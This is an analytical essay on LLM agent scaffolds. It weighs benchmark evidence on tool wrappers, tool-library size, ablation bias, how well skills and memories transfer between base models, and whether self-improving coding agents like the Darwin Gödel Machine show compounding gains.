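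Here a gain in one part makes a gain in another more valuable. Starting from ten attempts and a checker with $\rho = 0.5$, perfecting the checker adds 0.77 and increasing the attempts to a hundred adds 0.48, but doing both adds 1.74, about 0.5 more than the two separate gains combined. This interaction is another reason progress in mathematics has been so fast.

### Tools that accept plain language

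A tool can fail because the agent chooses the wrong one, gives it the wrong input or misreads its output. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents HEART, a system built to address all three problems. HEART wraps each tool in a small language-model program that accepts a request in ordinary words, works out the exact inputs, runs the tool and reports the result or the error. The agent retrieves only the tools it needs from a library of 25,519. A planner breaks the user's request into steps, a router fills in the details of each step, and a verifier checks every result and can send the agent back to replan up to three times. All of these roles run on Qwen3-8B, a small model.

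Jin and colleagues removed each part in turn. ToolBench tests requests to thousands of real online services, and NESTFUL tests sequences in which the output of one tool has to become the input of the next.

| Version | ToolBench: tasks passed | NESTFUL: whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.1% | 44% |
| Without the router | 62.4% | 28% |
| Without the planner | 57.2% | 26% |
| Without the verifier | 47.6% | 15% |
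| Without the tool library and plain-language wrappers | 16.1% | 6% |

Removing the agent's method for using tools lowered scores the most, followed by removing its checks on what the tools returned. Removing planning had a smaller effect but still lowered scores by 18 points on both tests.

Jin and colleagues also upgraded parts of HEART from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4. They tested these versions on customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer operates some tools too.

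| Domain | GPT-5.4 without HEART | HEART on Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 for planning, routing and verifying | GPT-5.4 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 70% | 82% | 83% | 86% |
| Airline | 64% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Telecom | 56% | 62% | 63% | 68% |

Putting a much stronger model in three of the four roles added one or two points, and upgrading the tool wrappers as well added another three to five. The weaker wrappers seem to have kept the better planner and verifier from helping much, but confirming this would have required also testing a version with only the wrappers upgraded. These results deserve only modest weight because the differences are small and, in the mixed version's telecom results, a score that should move in one direction falls, rises and falls again as the test gets stricter.

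### When another tool is a burden

Each new tool lets the agent do more, but also gives it another chance to choose the wrong one. Tool descriptions also take up space in the context window. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read the user's request.

*HumanMCP* (2026) measured how often three small models picked the right tool as the list of tools grew. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 98.4% of the time with 10 tools and 88.2% with 100. The other two models lost between 9 and 10 percentage points. On average, each added tool lowered accuracy by about 0.11 points. If a wrong choice always fails the task, and a new tool raises success from zero to 60% on the tasks that need it, adding the tool improves overall success only if more than about one task in 540 needs it.

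Similar tools cause the most confusion. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), growing a library from 100 to 500 scientific tools sometimes lowered accuracy. Two calculators for the same branch of physics can use slightly different assumptions but have nearly identical descriptions. A search by meaning may return the wrong one, and if it returns both, the model has to tell them apart.

Larger models handle irrelevant tools better. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found that the performance of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B declined only slightly as it added such tools. Current frontier models may decline even less, but *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on real tool servers, leaves experiments with distracting tools to future work.

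HEART searches for a few relevant tools instead of listing them all. This adds another part that can fail, and the usual measure of the search's success can mislead. *The 99% Success Paradox* points out that a search looks nearly perfect if it returns so many candidates that one is bound to be useful. If 4 of 58 tools suit a task, choosing 29 at random would include at least one suitable tool 94% of the time, but it would still leave the agent with a long list of tools.

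### What each part adds to the information

Planning, self-criticism and checks against the rules of the task mostly reorganise what the base model already knows or can read. The Modular Agentic Planner's monitor and EvoMem's verifier, for example, help by making the model apply its knowledge at the right moment. But neither can check whether a flight still has seats when a plan depends on it.

Tools and test runs supply facts of this kind. HEART's verifier combines the two kinds of work by using the model's judgement to assess the output of a tool that has run. A calculator is a borderline case. Its answer follows from numbers the model already has, but the calculator is much less likely than the model to get it wrong.

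The parts of an agent that bring in facts still depend on the parts that organise them. The three best models on *MCP-Atlas* complete between 78% and 82% of its tasks. Across all the models tested, nearly two thirds of the diagnosed failures were mistakes of reasoning, and faulty tool calls accounted for a smaller share. Connecting such an agent to another source of facts would therefore do little to prevent most of its failures.

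### Why an ablation can overstate a part's worth

Removing HEART's four components one at a time lowers its ToolBench score by 18, 13, 28 and 59 points. These losses add up to 117 points, but the complete system scores only 75. For the Modular Agentic Planner, the three losses add up to 113 points, and the complete system scores 74. Gains from components reinforcing one another count more than once in such totals, but some of the loss comes from how researchers carry out ablations.

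Engineers adjust the rest of an agent to suit each part, and an ablation then deletes the part without readjusting anything. Nobody would have designed the Modular Agentic Planner without its monitor, since GPT-4 with two examples does better. A fairer measure compares the complete agent with the best agent that lacks the part. In the notation of the Shapley value, where $N$ is the full set of parts, that is

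$$w_i = v(N) - \max_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} v(S)$$

An ablation replaces the maximum with $v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the score with only part $i$ removed. The maximum covers this score and others, so an ablation never gives a smaller value than $w_i$ and often gives a larger one. By ablation, the monitor is worth 47 points and the search 42, but $w_i$ is at most 28 for each, which is the gap between the full planner and GPT-4 with two examples. The 10 points that M-Plan lost without its retrieval step may overstate that step's worth for the same reason.

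Ablations can also remove more than one thing at once. HEART without its verifier scores the same as HEART with no new plans allowed, so the 27.5-point loss includes the effect of losing up to three more attempts. Allowing the same number of attempts without the verifier's feedback would show how much the feedback adds. The 59-point loss comes from removing both the tool library and the plain-language wrappers. The version without them also does worse than ToolLLaMA, a much older agent that passed 29% with a simple loop of reasoning and acting. This suggests that the remaining parts were badly suited to raw tools.

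Published results are also biased because developers usually drop parts that don't help before they write about a system. Suppose they try ten useless parts, and the measured effect of each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten will appear to add about 4.6 points, and they will probably keep it. If they then run the ablation on the same tasks, the part will seem useful again. A large enough set of new tasks would expose the mistake. The three-disk test of the Modular Agentic Planner had 24 puzzles, so the 24 points the planner lost without its task decomposer amount to about six puzzles.

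## Can parts be replaced one at a time, and how fast do they improve?

Engineers fit the parts of an agent to one another, which is one reason an ablation does so much damage. This fitting can also make a part harder to replace. Herd expected agents to improve quickly because many people could work on separate parts at once, with few resources. That will happen only if a new part works with the old ones and finding a good one takes few resources.

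### Where one part meets another

An interface is the set of conventions two parts must both follow to work together. The interface between a base model and a tool includes the tool's name, its description and the exact format of a request. The interface between a memory and a planner may be only the wording of the stored notes.

In the billing repair, suppose an engineer installs a faster test tool that reports results as numeric codes. If the scaffold still searches the output for the word "FAILED", it finds nothing and treats every test as passed. The better tool then makes the agent worse, with no error message to show the cause.

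Changes outside the agent can have the same effect. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (February 2026) gives the example of an agent that calculates response times from a company's server logs and stops working when an update to the logging software renames a field.

A base model can also fail to use a part that works. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, gave agents a library of skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. An agent had to request a skill before the scaffold showed it the text. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in 96% of its attempts, but Qwen3-32B did so in 25%. In one attempt, Qwen identified the right skill but put the request inside a larger command. The scaffold accepted only separate requests, so the instructions were never added to the context window.

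Language models handle changes in wording much better than ordinary programs do, which supports Herd's view that these models make parts easier to connect. But the code around the model is still an ordinary program, so a change in wording can break it.

### Giving one agent another's skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of moving a part from one agent to another. The Voyager agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. GPT-4 writes a short program for each task, such as making a stone shovel. If a second call to GPT-4 confirms that the program worked, the agent saves it in a skill library. For a new task, the agent fetches the five stored programs whose descriptions best match the task.

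The researchers then placed agents with no possessions in a new world and set them four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. They also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT.

| Agent | Successes without the library | Successes with the library |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Voyager | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The library clearly helped AutoGPT, which had not built it, and Wang and colleagues call it a "plug-and-play asset". But AutoGPT with the library still did far worse than Voyager without it. The library raised Voyager's success rate by 25 percentage points less than AutoGPT's (an interaction of −25 points), mostly because Voyager had almost no room to improve. It did make Voyager faster, cutting its successful attempts from 30 rounds of prompting to about 19.

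The transfer was also easier than most would be. Wang and colleagues had rebuilt AutoGPT to run on GPT-4 and to control the game through the same commands, so the stored programs ran unchanged. Their result covers moving a library to another scaffold but does not show what happens when the base model changes.

### What survives a change of base model

Written skills often still work after the model is replaced. *SkillSmith* (2026) built skills for Qwen3.6-27B and then loaded the same files into two other models. The table gives scores on two tests of office work and everyday apps.

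| Base model | AppWorld | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36% → 79% | 51% → 89% |
| Qwen3.6-30B-A3B | 3% → 23% | 29% → 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18% → 66% | 74% → 82% |

Every model gained, but by anywhere from 8 to 48 points, so an engineer can't predict how much a skill will help one model from how much it helped another. In medicine, *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026) also found that skills learned by DeepSeek-V3.2 helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Qwen model.

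An agent can do better with a memory built by a stronger model than with its own. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) tested agents that write low-level code for AI chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64.8% of 88 problems with the memory it had built itself and 72.7%, or seven more problems, with one built by the stronger GLM-5.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still did much worse than GLM-5.2, so the memory transferred some of what the stronger model had learned but not its ability.

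A skill's performance on its original model is a poor predictor of how well it will transfer. *SkillAdam* (2026) compared two methods of writing skills with GPT-5.5, then used the skills unchanged on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Both sets seem to have scored about 83% on GPT-5.5, but on GPT-5.4-mini one averaged 67.8% and the other 63.1%. Drawing on several models may help. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills distilled from the work of several models reached 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model.

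Transferring a part to another model sometimes achieves little. *AgenticSTS* (2026) built a memory and skills for a long strategy game using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won six of ten games with them and three of ten without. Qwen and DeepSeek models won none of their five games with or without them. So few games are weak evidence about the skills, but they show that a good memory and skills can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task.

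Raw records of past work carry a less obvious risk, which is that a new model may copy the old one's way of working. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched base models partway through a series of related shopping, travel and search tasks. The new model received the old one's full history, including its reasoning. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it began to work like the smaller model. In the shopping tasks, for example, it mentioned checking its work almost as rarely. It also scored lower than when it had handled all the earlier tasks itself. Across the pairs of models tested, such losses were smaller but generally remained when the researchers compared only runs with the same outcomes on the earlier tasks.

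A memory written by an old model can therefore cancel part of the benefit of a new one. Replacing the small model's full history with summaries raised the larger model's average score from 23.7% to 29.9%, still below its score without a switch. When the small model took over from the large one, summaries lowered its score from 28.6% to 14.7%, perhaps because the full history contained useful examples of how to work.

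Choi and colleagues then switched models three times within each series. They summarised only the weaker model's records, and only when handing over to the stronger model. This beat passing on the raw history in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 18.6 points. An engineer who upgrades a base model may need to revise its memory too, and the right revision depends on which model wrote each record.

A memory stored as numbers needs even more refitting. *RPMem* (2026) describes a system that compresses past sessions into a numerical state, which a trained decoder converts into adjustments to the base model. Engineers can keep the stored state when they change the base model, but they have to retrain the decoder to suit the new model's layers.

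### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

An agent that writes code can also edit its own scaffold, so an engineer isn't needed at each step. Two projects tried this in 2025. Both kept the model's weights fixed, so any gain had to come from better tools, prompts and procedures.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) began with an agent that could open files, overwrite them, run commands and call on several helper agents. In each round, the best version so far, judged by benchmark scores, cost and speed, studied the results of earlier versions, chose one improvement and added it to the agent's code. The agent gave itself more precise editing tools and a way to find where a program defines a name.

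After 15 rounds and about $7,000, its score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, had risen from 17% to 51%. It had peaked at 53% one round earlier. The rise was uneven, and the score fell from 44% to 27% in round 13. Averaging the rounds in groups of five makes the trend easier to see.

| Rounds | Average score | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | 17% |
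| 1–5 | 24% | 38% |
| 6–10 | 38% | 47% |
| 11–15 | 44% | 53% |

The average rose by 14 points between the first and second groups and by 6 between the second and third. The scores are noisy, but they show no sign of acceleration. Robeyns and colleagues stopped each attempt after five minutes, so part of the early gain came from working fast enough to finish. They found that early ideas shaped later ones, and a run that started with a poor idea often kept producing variations on it.

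The same method achieved little on mathematics and science questions. The agent often just passed the question to a reasoning model, and the scaffold's extra reasoning steps may have interrupted that model's own reasoning.

The other project took its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system keeps an archive of every working version. In each round it picks a parent, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a failed task and proposes a new feature, and the parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy on ten problems and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more.

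Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On 50 exercises from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full set, the same agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2% at the start, so the gain was nearly a third smaller. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick the best of many versions using a small set of problems.

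Many of the new features were ones human engineers also build, such as viewing part of a file, making several attempts and choosing the best, or rejecting a repair that changes only the tests. How well they worked with other base models varied widely.

| Test and new base model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
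| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues say that both sets of results show improvements that generalise. The SWE-bench Verified results support this, but the Polyglot scaffold, which was evolved with o3-mini, barely improved the Claude models' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold and the model also reinforced each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 10 points higher than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both used the evolved scaffold, but no higher when both used the original.

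Both projects relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reached 50% to 53%. OpenHands, a scaffold written by people, scored 51% with the same model on the 200 problems that Zhang and colleagues used. The two projects did not use identical problems, so the similar scores may be partly luck. But they suggest that self-editing caught up with good human engineering and then approached a limit set by the base model.

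### Testing costs more than changing

One agent can write a new tool in perhaps an hour, but finding out whether it helps takes much longer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one version on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350, and 41 of the 80 new versions worked well enough to reach that stage. Those tests cost roughly $14,000, about two thirds of the total. Testing a version on 60 Polyglot exercises with a cheaper model cost $5, so Herd's claim that experiments are cheap depends heavily on how much the task costs to test.

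Testing each change to an agent is worth the money. The agentic-evolution study used one model to improve another agent's notes and tools. The improving model diagnosed failures, planned a change, wrote it and checked it before accepting it. On 50 tasks involving everyday apps, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 32% to 64% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 56% to 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 86% and gained only 4 points.

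The researchers then removed one step of the process at a time. Removing the check did the most damage, because the agent accumulated faulty tools, including some with syntax errors. Without planning, the model making the improvements sometimes changed a tool but not the agent's instructions for using it, another example of the interface problem. With any one step removed, the updated agent still outperformed the agent that received no updates.

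### Does a better agent make better improvements?

Rising scores don't show that an improved agent is better at making the next improvement. To test whether it is, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, even as the agents in the archive improved. Another version kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) | New agents that could still edit code |
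|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50% | 38% | 51% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% | 33% |

The complete system scored 11 points higher on one test and 10 points higher on the other. Three complete runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% and varied by only about 2 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference there. This is evidence of the feedback that Herd's argument depends on.

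The feedback was modest, however. The unimproved agent still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench Verified. The improved agents mainly broke their own code less often, producing about 41 working versions compared with 26. The average gain per working version was 0.73 points in both cases. The complete system also cost more than twice as much, at about $730 per point gained compared with about $530 for the simpler version. Extra money might not have closed the gap, though, because later points are harder to gain and the simpler version was levelling off.

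Parts of the loop also never improved. The o1 model chose what to work on in every round, and the rules for selecting parents stayed fixed. Robeyns and colleagues let their agent choose its own improvements and found that getting good ideas from it was the hardest part.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are better at improving agents. Lin and colleagues had seven models write updates for the same three agents. On each of three tests, the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points. Updates by Qwen3.5-9B, a very small model, raised scores on one test by 3.8 points, and updates by Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. In one task the two models wrote almost the same procedure. If a much better base model writes barely better updates, a slightly better scaffold is unlikely to start a rapid feedback loop.

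The agentic-evolution study, which has several of the same authors, found the opposite. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more when Sonnet wrote its updates than when Haiku did, and it gained the most when Opus wrote them. The experiment tested only one agent on 50 tasks. Its updates were also more elaborate, and Haiku had more room to improve. Using a stronger model to write updates may help when there are difficult problems to diagnose, but make little difference when a short list of instructions is enough.

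The study also proposes an "evolution-scaling hypothesis", under which the best achievable performance always rises with the computing power used for improvement. Scores rose throughout a test of up to 12 rounds, with a substantial gain in the first. But the hypothesis could be true without any acceleration, because scores can keep rising while levelling off towards a limit. The model making the improvements stayed the same throughout. It could use tools and tests saved in earlier rounds, which might have made later updates better, but we can't tell from rising scores alone whether they did.

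### Later systems start higher and gain less

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, collects results from later systems. The last column, calculated from the survey's figures, is the share of the original failures that each system removed.

| System | What it changes | SWE-bench Verified | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its own code | 17.0% → 53.0% | 43% |
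| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 20.0% → 50.0% | 38% |
| HarnessFix | Scaffold | 45.3% → 57.3% | 22% |
| MemCoder | Memory of past code changes | 68.4% → 77.8% | 30% |
| Live-SWE-agent | Tools, during a task | 70.6% → 75.4% | 16% |
| SWE-Pruner | What stays in the context window | 70.6% → 72.0% | 5% |

The systems used different base models and sometimes only part of the benchmark, so the results in the table are not directly comparable. But the two largest gains came from the agents that started with the lowest scores. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they held the method fixed. On the same benchmark, updates raised the score of a model that began at 21% by as much as 19 points, but raised the scores of three Claude models that began between 66% and 74% by less than 3 points.

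Some newer designs try to make the fixed parts of the loop changeable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved in more than one field. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (October 2026), HELIX and SIA are among the projects that update the scaffold and the base model's weights together. Such systems could escape the limit set by a fixed model, but their gains would not be evidence about replacing one part at a time.

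### What a compounding curve would look like

Let $g(m,a)$ be the improvement per dollar when an agent of quality $m$ modifies an agent of quality $a$. In a self-improving agent both are equal to its current quality $q$. If $t$ is the money spent so far, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = g(q,q), \qquad \frac{d^2q}{dt^2} = g\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial m} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the benefit of a better improver. The second is usually negative, because an agent tends to find the easy improvements early. Progress speeds up only if the first term outweighs the second.

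The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with the original agent suggests that the first term is positive. Over the Self-Improving Coding Agent's 15 rounds, the sum of the two terms seems to have been negative. These experiments look like searches that become somewhat more efficient over time but still have diminishing returns. None of them shows dynamic compounding strong enough to accelerate progress.

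Ordinary search has the same diminishing returns as repeated attempts at one task. If each new version's quality varies at random around the same average, increasing the number of versions from ten to 100 improves the best one by 0.97 standard deviations. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 costs ten times as much and adds only 0.73. If improvements compounded, each extra $1,000 would buy a larger gain than the last. Evidence of compounding would have to come from new problems, with the base model fixed and scores well below the maximum, since any percentage flattens as it approaches 100.

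A more direct test would have the agents from after 0, 20, 40 and 60 rounds each make the same number of changes to the same original agent, on the same budget. If the later agents produced larger gains, that would mean improvement compounds, and the size of the difference would measure how strongly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), comes close to measuring this because it scores an agent by its whole line of descendants. However, it uses the score to choose which agents to develop further, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether the ability to improve agents keeps rising from one generation to the next.
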